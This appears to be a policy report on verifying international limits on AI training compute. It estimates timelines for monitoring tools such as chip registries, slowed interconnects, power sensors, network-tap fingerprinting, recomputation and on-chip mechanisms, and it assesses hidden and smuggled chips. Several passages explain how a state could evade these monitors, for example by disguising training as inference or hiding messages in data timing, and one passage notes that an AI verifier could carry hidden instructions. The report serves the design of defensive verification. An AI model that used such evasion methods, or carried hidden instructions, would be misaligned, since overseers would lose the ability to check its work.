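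Missiles are also easier to verify than AI chips. War on the Rocks describes missile silos as large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It places AI chips between the two, because data centers are conspicuous but have many uses. Destroying a missile is also permanent, and a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful when the threshold treaty took effect in 1990 as when it was signed in 1974. A limit on compute would need revising as algorithms improved, especially over a delay that long.

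Some nuclear agreements also depended on rough parity. Neither superpower expected a modest violation to win the Cold War, because each could still destroy the other. A government that thinks a short lead in AI could become permanent has no such assurance. Its position may be closer to that of 1946, when one side was ahead, the other was trying to catch up, and both were unsure how long the lead would last. The 1946 case is the only one in the table that ended without even a temporary limit.

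Seven cases are too few to show how often either order works, particularly when the same two countries dominate most of them and each negotiation carried over arguments from the one before. Looking only at nuclear cases also affects the conclusion. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then violated it with a huge secret weapons program that ran until the early 1990s. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn the program's true scale until defectors described it. Adding that case to the table would make limits without monitoring look worse, whereas a reader who sees only the nuclear cases could reasonably cite the threshold treaty, whose limit held for more than a decade without agreed monitoring.

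## How long the monitoring tools take to build, from estimates and pilot tests

Inspectors could begin counting declared chips within months of a political decision to let them in. Tools to find out what the chips are computing, without exposing the owner's secrets, would probably take several years to develop. The monitoring period could therefore be short if inspectors can check the planned limit by looking at equipment, but much longer if they need to know what the equipment is computing.

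### Where the estimates come from

Scher and Thiergart give the most detailed timetable, estimating how long each of dozens of tools would take to design and put into use. They assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that finding thousands of people to install the equipment would be easy. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures, which they produced quickly.

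Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about the technical problem. They assume that developers will be able to train a model across many small data centers almost as efficiently as in one large one, and that better algorithms may rapidly reduce the compute needed. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties might have to cover. Even so, they expect that a few years of intense effort would make rules on data-center computation verifiable. They also compare today with the situation after five years of effort, as a scenario rather than a forecast. They expect most AI computation to remain unverifiable if there is no political will.

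Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of those answers still need research. The three studies broadly agree that the tools are feasible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had done them, because Aaron Scher also worked on the Harack study and Miles Brundage worked on both the Harack and Baker studies.

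All these estimates count from the start of a serious effort, so they cannot be converted to calendar dates. In 2026, IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, "by some optimistic measures". Scher and Thiergart rate a tool's feasibility as medium if fewer than 200 experts could probably make the missing innovation in a year. A tool that needed nearly 200 experts for a year would take the whole field of 50 about four years, and the list contains many medium-rated tools.

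### Counting chips and questioning people

A chip registry is the quickest tool to set up. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have one in under a year, along with a registry of data centers that hold no AI chips now but could later. They suggest requiring registration for any data center that uses more than a megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s. Thousands of sites worldwide, perhaps tens of thousands, would exceed that threshold.

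Inspectors can test a registry without examining every chip. If an owner has secretly moved some of the chips away, the chance that a random check of n registry entries finds at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ

Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but 500 are missing. Inspectors who check 59 entries have a 95% chance of detecting that chips are missing. If only 50 are missing, they need to check about 600 entries for the same chance, which is still manageable for a small team.

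The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell one chip from another. An owner could fake ordinary serial numbers, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to take one to three years to develop identifiers that a determined state cannot fake. In the meantime, inspectors could watch the chips on camera and guard the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. Joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a site would take up to two years to arrange.

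New data centers are easier to check. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a facility with its plans during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. All these checks require the inspected party to let foreigners into the building, but not to show them any code.

Staff may also report violations that monitoring equipment misses. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as ready to use because they need no new technology. Staff could meet inspectors regularly in private, so that no single meeting would identify an informant, and be rewarded for reporting violations. Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But a state could assign a secret project to a small, closely watched group. That group could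 be even smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering, so whistleblower programs may become less effective even as technical methods improve.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors can prevent some large training runs without knowing what any chip is computing. A data center could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would examine the cables and switches, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to two years, mostly to adapt existing networking equipment.

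The method works because training usually needs far more communication between groups of chips than generating text does. If a group running a finished model produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, it has to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. If several such groups were training a model with 100 billion weights, they would have to exchange updates to those weights repeatedly. At two bytes per weight, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a link carrying one megabyte a second. A large training run normally involves many thousands of updates.

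Developers are learning to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to revise the limit on link speed over time. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such methods will fully make up for slow links. They are more concerned that developers might use most of their compute to run models that generate training data, which slow links would barely affect. Slow links could also stop permitted services that produce images or video.

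The protection this method gives also depends on the ceiling for training runs, because each group of chips can still train a model by itself. By the figures in the MIRI draft treaty, 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, in about three months, but would need about 25 years for a run of 10²⁶. Groups of 128 are therefore small enough to enforce the higher ceiling but much too large for the lower one. Smaller groups would help, but Scher and Thiergart say that efficient inference can take from dozens to a few hundred chips, so groups of 16 would slow down permitted work as well.

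### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip uses more electricity under heavy load than when idle. Inspectors could meter the power going to each rack or chip, estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare the total with the work the owner declared. A large unexplained remainder would suggest undeclared work.

The remainder will never be zero. Older chips use more power for the same work, and some programs repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an honest owner declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Unless inspectors can confirm the repetition, they will either accuse honest owners of cheating or leave dishonest ones able to hide a lot of computation.

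If inspectors can account for all but 5% of the work at a site with 10,000 of the illustrative chips used earlier, the remainder is equivalent to the work of 500 chips. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days but would need almost 16 years for 10²⁶. At this one site, a 5% error would therefore be acceptable under the high ceiling but too large under the low one. A state that could combine the remainders from 100 such sites could complete the 10²⁶ run in 58 days, so these estimates depend heavily on how efficiently training can be spread across many data centers.

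Power readings might also show what kind of work a chip is doing, since training and inference tend to produce different patterns. Researchers have sorted workloads this way, but nobody in those experiments was trying to fool them. A state could make training resemble inference by running it less efficiently, and Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could accept the lost time. As an improvement, they suggest that inspectors read the code once while recording the chips' power use and network traffic, then later check only that the readings still match. The owner would have to show the code again after every major change, which could happen often at a company developing new models.

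Scher and Thiergart expect suitable sensors to take one to three years, partly because manufacturers would have to produce them in very large numbers. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months. The estimates may differ partly because of the number of sensors needed. Baker and colleagues note that accurate measurements might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices, whereas one per rack would be much quicker to install but less precise.

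#### Fingerprinting the data

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps, which copy passing data, on every cable that carries information between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would turn the data into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the original. An auditor could later choose some hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the rules. If the owner sent altered data, its hash would not match the one recorded by the tap.

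The design tries to remove a common source of mistrust by not making either side rely on a processor that the other might have tampered with. It copies the signal by splitting the light in an optical fibre, and the two sides generate any random numbers jointly. It also has to block hidden messages that fingerprints can't catch, such as those encoded in small changes to the timing of the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months and that the parts would cost little.

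Taps at the edge of a data center show only the data that enters and leaves. Monitoring the computation inside requires tapping the connections between individual chips. Baker and colleagues warn that this would require new versions of some of the most advanced networking hardware, which is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. The few months that Cankaya and colleagues mention would therefore be enough to build a useful part of a monitoring system, but that part could not check a training run by itself.

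### Re-running a sample of the work

Recomputation gives much more detailed evidence. While a model is training, the data center regularly saves the weights and the code, data and settings needed to repeat the next stretch of work, and gives the verifier fingerprints of these records. The verifier picks some stretches at random for the trusted data center to re-run, and learns only whether the results match.

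The sampling formula for missing chips applies here too. If 1% of the declared stretches are false, re-running 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch, however many were declared. The verifier therefore needs much less computing power than the data center it is checking.

Deciding whether two results match is difficult because chips round their calculations, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. If a chip keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check a commercial AI provider's work that allows for these differences. The customer first confirms that the records match their fingerprints, then repeats a block of the calculation and accepts the result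 if the difference is below a set tolerance. That may be enough for a business dispute, but a rival state would look for ways to exploit the tolerance.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to check inference on Nvidia chips without any tolerance for numerical differences. The operator must record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and, with most current software, how many requests they processed together. A verifier can then reproduce the output exactly, without slowing down the original work. The method does not cover programs that use certain operations whose order can vary. It is designed to catch an operator who misreports part of a large volume of work, which is close to what an arms control inspector would want to know.

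A match proves that the declared work produces the declared result, but the chips may also have done something else, so inspectors still need power readings or other measurements to account for the rest of the chips' time. Inspectors must also check that a developer has not split one forbidden run into several smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring each run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, so that a developer cannot secretly continue from an earlier model.

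They expect recomputation to take one to five years, and the trusted data center one to six. The second range matters more, because the secrets involved are among the most valuable a government or company has. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifying state supply and operate the computers, while the inspected state guards the outside of the building and restricts what information can leave. Each side would still worry about the chips because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Both of their designs depend on such a neutral data center, so a monitoring device that was ready in several months would have to wait for it.

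### Putting the monitor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious hardware-enabled mechanisms in these studies. Their secure processor could record samples of the chip's memory, and could also control which other chips the chip communicates with or let it run only while it holds a valid licence. An international body could update the rules remotely, so states would not have to settle every detail of a limit before manufacturers built the hardware.

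Scher and Thiergart estimate that the main design would take two to five years. A version that technicians could add to existing chips might be ready sooner. They estimate that a simple version that only reports location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the same functions into new AI chips would take longer, because new chips need more than a year to make up a large share of the world's computing power.

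A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. Although the physics is simple, Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years to set up these checks, because current chips may not protect their secret keys well enough.

Past chip security failures give some reason for their caution. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student broke a highly certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in certain Intel and AMD security technologies. Companies can fix faulty software with an update, but some hardware flaws are permanent. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong argument for keeping the monitor separate from the chip.

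Accepting the device also requires more trust than accepting an inspector, because a monitor that can enforce a limit can also be used to switch off a rival's chips in a crisis. States could require several parties to approve any shutdown order, or limit the device to reporting violations, but they would still have to convince each other that it had no hidden functions.

| Tool | What it can establish | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | What the inspected party has to allow |
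|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip counts | Declared chips are where the owner claims | Under 1 year | Visits to data centers |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Separate groups are not training one model together | 1–2 years | Visits, cameras and some loss of service |
| Power and traffic sensors | Roughly how much work the chips do, and perhaps what kind | 1–3 years | Devices on site, and sometimes a look at the code |
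| Recomputation | Declared work really produces the declared result | 1–5 years, or 1–6 for the trusted data center | Code, data and weights, inside a protected site |
| FlexHEG | What each chip is doing and whether it is allowed | 2–5 years | A sealed device attached to or built into each chip |

### From designs to tested equipment

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that could begin to replace these estimates with evidence. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring. The red team controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. The article gives no results from either project, so the pilots are not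 yet evidence that the tools work.

Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has also used security features already in some AI chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing. The features are meant to let one side test a model without copying it, while preventing the owner from seeing or altering the test. The tests were useful practice for one part of verification, although the participants were all trying to make them work.

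Cooperative pilots are a good way to measure cost, slowdowns and false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one job in 10,000 and a data center runs 100,000 jobs a day, inspectors will have to investigate ten false alarms a day. A pilot on a single rack could reveal that problem before any government depended on the system.

Pilot tests are much weaker evidence of how a tool would perform against a hostile state. A government that wanted to cheat could have the equipment in its own buildings for months, demand help from its chip manufacturers, and spend billions of dollars. A red team can prove that a tool has a weakness by defeating it, but a failed attack is little evidence that the tool is secure. Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate of similar attempts could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher for a state, which could test many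 methods in private and use only the best.

IFP proposes a research program with harder tests. A consortium of government, industry and philanthropists would fund engineers and give them access to hardware, which is expensive for a small team. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. These sums are small for a government that considers the risks serious, so the shortage of trained people may outlast the shortage of equipment.

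The consortium would offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as telling from power readings what kind of work a chip is doing. It would also run a larger contest in which each team receives a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements about how to use them. Organizers would reward a team for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would give competitors a reason to look for weaknesses that a cooperative partner might overlook, although no prize would match what a government might hope to gain from a lead in AI.

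IFP's program ends with a pilot data center designed for verification from the start. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. They have more relevant skills than most red teams, but they might prefer to keep a weakness secret if they could use it against China. Chinese officials would want to run their own tests before trusting the design. IFP also recommends a separate military research program modelled on Project Vela.

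Baker and colleagues propose building prototypes first, then having expert attackers test them, and starting mass production only after that. This order avoids manufacturing millions of faulty devices, but if the attackers found a serious weakness, the designers would have to start again. For tools that have to withstand a hostile government, the upper ends of Scher and Thiergart's ranges therefore seem more realistic than the lower ends.

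### Whether present tools are enough

IFP argues that without better verification technology, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it", because governments could check only blunt limits. MIRI's summary of the Scher and Thiergart study says physical inspections "could be implemented almost immediately with current technology". MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chips inspectors could not check.

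Both claims are right about different limits:

| Limit | What inspectors have to establish | Likely time to prepare | Other work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared AI chips stay off | The chips have no power | Under a year, including the chip count | Everything those chips do |
| Separate groups of chips do not train together | The links between groups stay slow | 1–2 years | Probably image and video services |
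| No training run exceeds a ceiling | Runs match their declarations, and declared work accounts for almost all chip time | 1–6 years | Little |
| AI systems do not carry out certain kinds of AI research | What each system is working on | At least a few years, going by Harack and colleagues | Little, if inspectors can recognize the research |

A high ceiling on training runs could take effect earlier than the third row suggests, because inspectors could rely on slow links and rough power readings. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, those tools might give reasonable assurance about declared sites after a year or two. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require either the precise tools or the widespread shutdowns that IFP wants to avoid. None of these methods would detect an undeclared facility.

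The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to pace automated AI development, which belongs in the last row. An AI system that designs experiments or writes code for its successor is running inference, as it does when answering a customer's question. Slow links would hardly affect it, and it might never start a training run large enough to exceed a ceiling. Recomputation could show which model ran and what it produced, but somebody would still have to decide whether the output was forbidden research or ordinary programming.

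IFP suggests that a trusted AI system could make that judgement, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory of everything it had read. Baker and colleagues think this may become feasible but are unsure when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough. Both governments would also have to trust the system with their secrets, and its makers could have given it hidden instructions.

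Human inspectors could do the same job sooner if governments let them read the code. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for this and consider it fairly easy technically. To stop inspectors from passing on what they learned, governments could require them to live at the site and restrict their contact with home until the information was out of date. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the information might be out of date in only a few months, or at most a couple of years.

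## What waiting costs, from chip counts and efficiency trends

Inspectors may have to wait one to six years for the tools to check compliance with a ceiling on training runs. Meanwhile, developers buy more chips and learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. The most widely cited estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 15 in 18 months. A government that spent those 18 months improving its count of a rival's chips might have to find between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the hidden chips to be as safe as when it started.

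### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory begin *How to Catch a GPU* with the principle that any hardware capable of breaking an agreement must be under control. Inspectors therefore have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find the chips that already exist elsewhere. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation can get before the methods stop working, a size they call the enforcement breaking point.

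The methods for the first two jobs still work well when violations need fewer chips. Inspectors check monitored chips one by one, so the number a violation needs matters little, and in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to the building. Very few companies are involved in making new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track chips from those factories or, if tracking failed, halt production.

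Searching for existing chips gets much harder as sites shrink, because a small data center looks like an ordinary building. The times in this table come from MIRI's draft treaty, and the descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Time to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
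| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Scher and colleagues assume the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. A less skilled team would take longer.

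The claim that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts rests on one public project, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to locate the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

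Electricity records are of limited help in finding violations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the threshold for a violation from 10,000 chips to 100 therefore adds thousands of data centers to the places to check, along with a much larger number of supermarkets, cold stores and other buildings that draw steady power all day. A site with its own generator would not appear in electricity companies' records.

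These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They find that the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitored chips than on hidden ones, but they stop short of concluding that researchers should shift to finding hidden sites, because progress there may be harder.

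### How many chips anyone can account for

The most complete public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. They also report that Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them, and has identified facilities that house about 3 million, or 15% of the total.

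The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so the 85% of chips it didn't locate aren't necessarily hidden. Owners know where their chips are, and Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute. Honest declarations from these five would cover most of the world's capacity within days.

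Epoch AI's summary page *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Applied to the 20.2 million chips, those shares give about 14.5 million and 2 million. If each government could account for 99% of the other's chips, about 145,000 American chips and 20,000 Chinese chips would remain unaccounted for. Gathered at one site, those American chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days, and the Chinese ones in about 58. The same accuracy therefore protects China much less, so China may reasonably ask for a more thorough count than it offers.

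About 4.5 million chips have no identified corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of them and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day.

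All these totals are already out of date. The ownership figures come from a database that Epoch AI launched in April 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, with a capacity of about 2 million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the 20.2 million.

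Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents may also understate growth in the kind of AI use that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was about. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have improved in memory and communication as well as speed.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Smuggled chips matter for verification because the last buyer listed in the usual sales records is not the one who ended up with them.

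Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equal to some 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, and gave about 700,000.

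The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It bases the central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch.

Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But these estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. Some of the evidence behind them is also weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces,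 which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently, and the figures cover only one route.

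The Chinese total above seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the alleged cases at a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. That legal and domestic compute comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. The smuggled chips are probably counted under other owners or still listed under the company that first bought them. An American inspector who relied on the published figure could therefore underestimate China's stock by a third or more.

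Most of these chips are probably scattered. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. It would take 300 H100s 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that gathered 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could complete the same run in less than two days.

### What 18 months does to a threshold

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, based on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3¹·⁵, or about 5.2, over 18 months.

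Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, which a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would take 117 days to reach. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, about 19 could do it in the same time 18 months later. If it fell sixfold a year, about 7 could. MIRI's draft treaty does not require owners to declare a group of 16 or fewer, so the group of 7 could go undeclared.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after 18 months | Chips that then match 100 of today's | Wait until 16 chips match 100 of today's |
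|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 35 | 32 months |
| 3-fold | 5.2-fold | 19 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 15-fold | 7 | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 32-fold | 3 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 465-fold | Fewer than 1 | 5 months |

Governments could tighten the rules to give the same protection after 18 months. At the threefold rate, the draft's ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and its limit on undeclared groups from 16 chips to 3. At the sixfold rate, the chip limit would have to fall to one. Inspectors would then be looking for equipment that a university department or a small company might own.

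Memory may limit a small cluster for longer than the table suggests. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one response to training spread across many small sites. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s together have only 1.28 terabytes of memory. Training needs much more memory than storing the weights, so a few chips could not train a model of that size efficiently, however long they ran. Developers could still train smaller models, which are also improving.

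The example also assumes that the danger begins at about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the capability needed 10²⁶ FLOP today, a 117-day run would take 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about the smallest site that satellites find reliably. After 18 months at the threefold rate, the run would take about 1,900, and the site would draw only 2 megawatts. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure in Anthony Aguirre's proposed ban, a run of the same length would take 100,000 today and 19,000 after the wait, so satellites would still have a good chance of finding it. Delay is therefore most harmful when a dangerous run already needs a site close to the limit of detection. If the site is ten times larger than that limit, governments can wait about two years at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate, before a violation becomes too small for satellites to find reliably.

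Legal training runs also grow during the wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and has probably already passed 10²⁶ FLOP. After 18 months at that rate, the largest run would use 11 times as much compute as today's largest. If better methods also made each operation 5.2 times as effective, that run would be equivalent to one using 58 times as much compute with today's methods.

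A later limit would not remove the models developers had already trained. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A model's owner would find it very hard to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If a dangerous model appeared during the monitoring period, inspectors would have to look for clusters far too small to see from above.

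Under a limit on compute alone, algorithms would keep getting more efficient, though perhaps more slowly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The figures in the table therefore measure the full effect of waiting only if the agreement would also have halted research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. If the agreement allowed that research, most of the loss would occur whether verification or limits came first, and waiting would add to it mainly through larger training runs and more chips.

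### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The International AI Safety Report cites a 2024 study's range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Barnett collects estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Ho and colleagues compare individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and find reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. They have little data and call this method quite unreliable.

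Part of the spread comes from the choice of models. Ho and colleagues look at models that used less compute than any earlier one of similar ability. Because these models are records, a single exceptional one can change the result a great deal, and a typical developer may be well behind. Records might still be the right measure for an arms control agreement, since a cheating state would use the best methods it could find.

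The studies also use different measures of performance. Some estimate how much compute a model needs to predict text to a given accuracy, while Ho and colleagues compare models by an overall capability score based on many tests. Developers can raise test scores in ways that barely improve text prediction, for instance by training on problems similar to those in the tests. A rate of efficiency improvement based on test scores may therefore be too high for the abilities that matter for a treaty, or a rate based on text prediction may be too low.

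*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which much of the efficiency gain from new methods appeared only in large training runs. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. The new study finds that in small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists but not about states, which could do runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred million times larger.

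The same study attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 training sizes, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future progress is just as uneven, a yearly average is a poor guide to any particular 18 months. The compute needed might hardly change during a monitoring period, or it might fall sharply within a few weeks of one discovery.

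A threefold to sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency seems a reasonable range for planning, with a serious chance of something faster. Very high estimates support early limits less than they seem to, because at 60-fold a year even a ceiling imposed today would lose most of its value within months unless governments stopped the research. Anyone who believes that rate should worry more about whether an agreement covers algorithms than about whether its limits begin this year or next.

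### What governments gain by waiting

Most clearly, early monitoring can stop the number of untracked chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

About 22% of the world's chip stock has no identified corporate owner. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and that share stayed the same, the untraced part would rise from 4.5 million to about 19 million in 18 months. Tracking chips at the factories from the first day would keep it at or below 4.5 million. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to link many small sites into one large training run. The main complication is China's own chip industry, since the United States would need access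 to Chinese factories too.

Governments can get this benefit without delaying any limit, because they can track the output of a few factories whether a limit already applies or never will. The benefit is a good reason to begin monitoring soon, but if the monitoring period consisted only of research on better tools, the stock of untracked chips would keep growing.

Tracking only new chips also leaves existing ones unmonitored. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up only a quarter of the world's capacity after 18 months, but Scher and colleagues argue that they would still matter because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand hidden chips can do as much in a world with 85 million chips as in one with 20 million.

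#### A better first count

More time would also allow a better baseline declaration. Authorities could compare owners' declarations with several years of manufacturers' sales records, and interview the people who build and cool data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand over chips or move them into monitored buildings, and buying broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

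After 18 months at the threefold rate, one hidden chip can do what 5.2 could do before. If a rival starts with a million hidden chips, inspectors must find 81% of them, leaving about 190,000, just to keep the rival's ability at its starting level. At the twofold rate they must find 65%, and at the sixfold rate 93%.

These targets are demanding because inspectors will find the easiest chips first, in large buildings with ordinary paperwork, while the last tenth may belong to a state working hard to conceal them. Finding half the hidden chips would be an achievement, but the rival could still do more with the other half than it could have done with all of them 18 months earlier. This comparison again assumes that an immediate limit would have stopped efficiency research.

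#### Replacing old chips

The longest wait would be for chips with built-in monitoring to replace the ones in use. Developing the security features may take two to five years. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might then take another four years, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They hope engineers could instead retrofit the old chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. Even the fastest route, with two years of development and one of retrofitting, would take three years. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold over that time, so about 4 chips could do work that had required 100.

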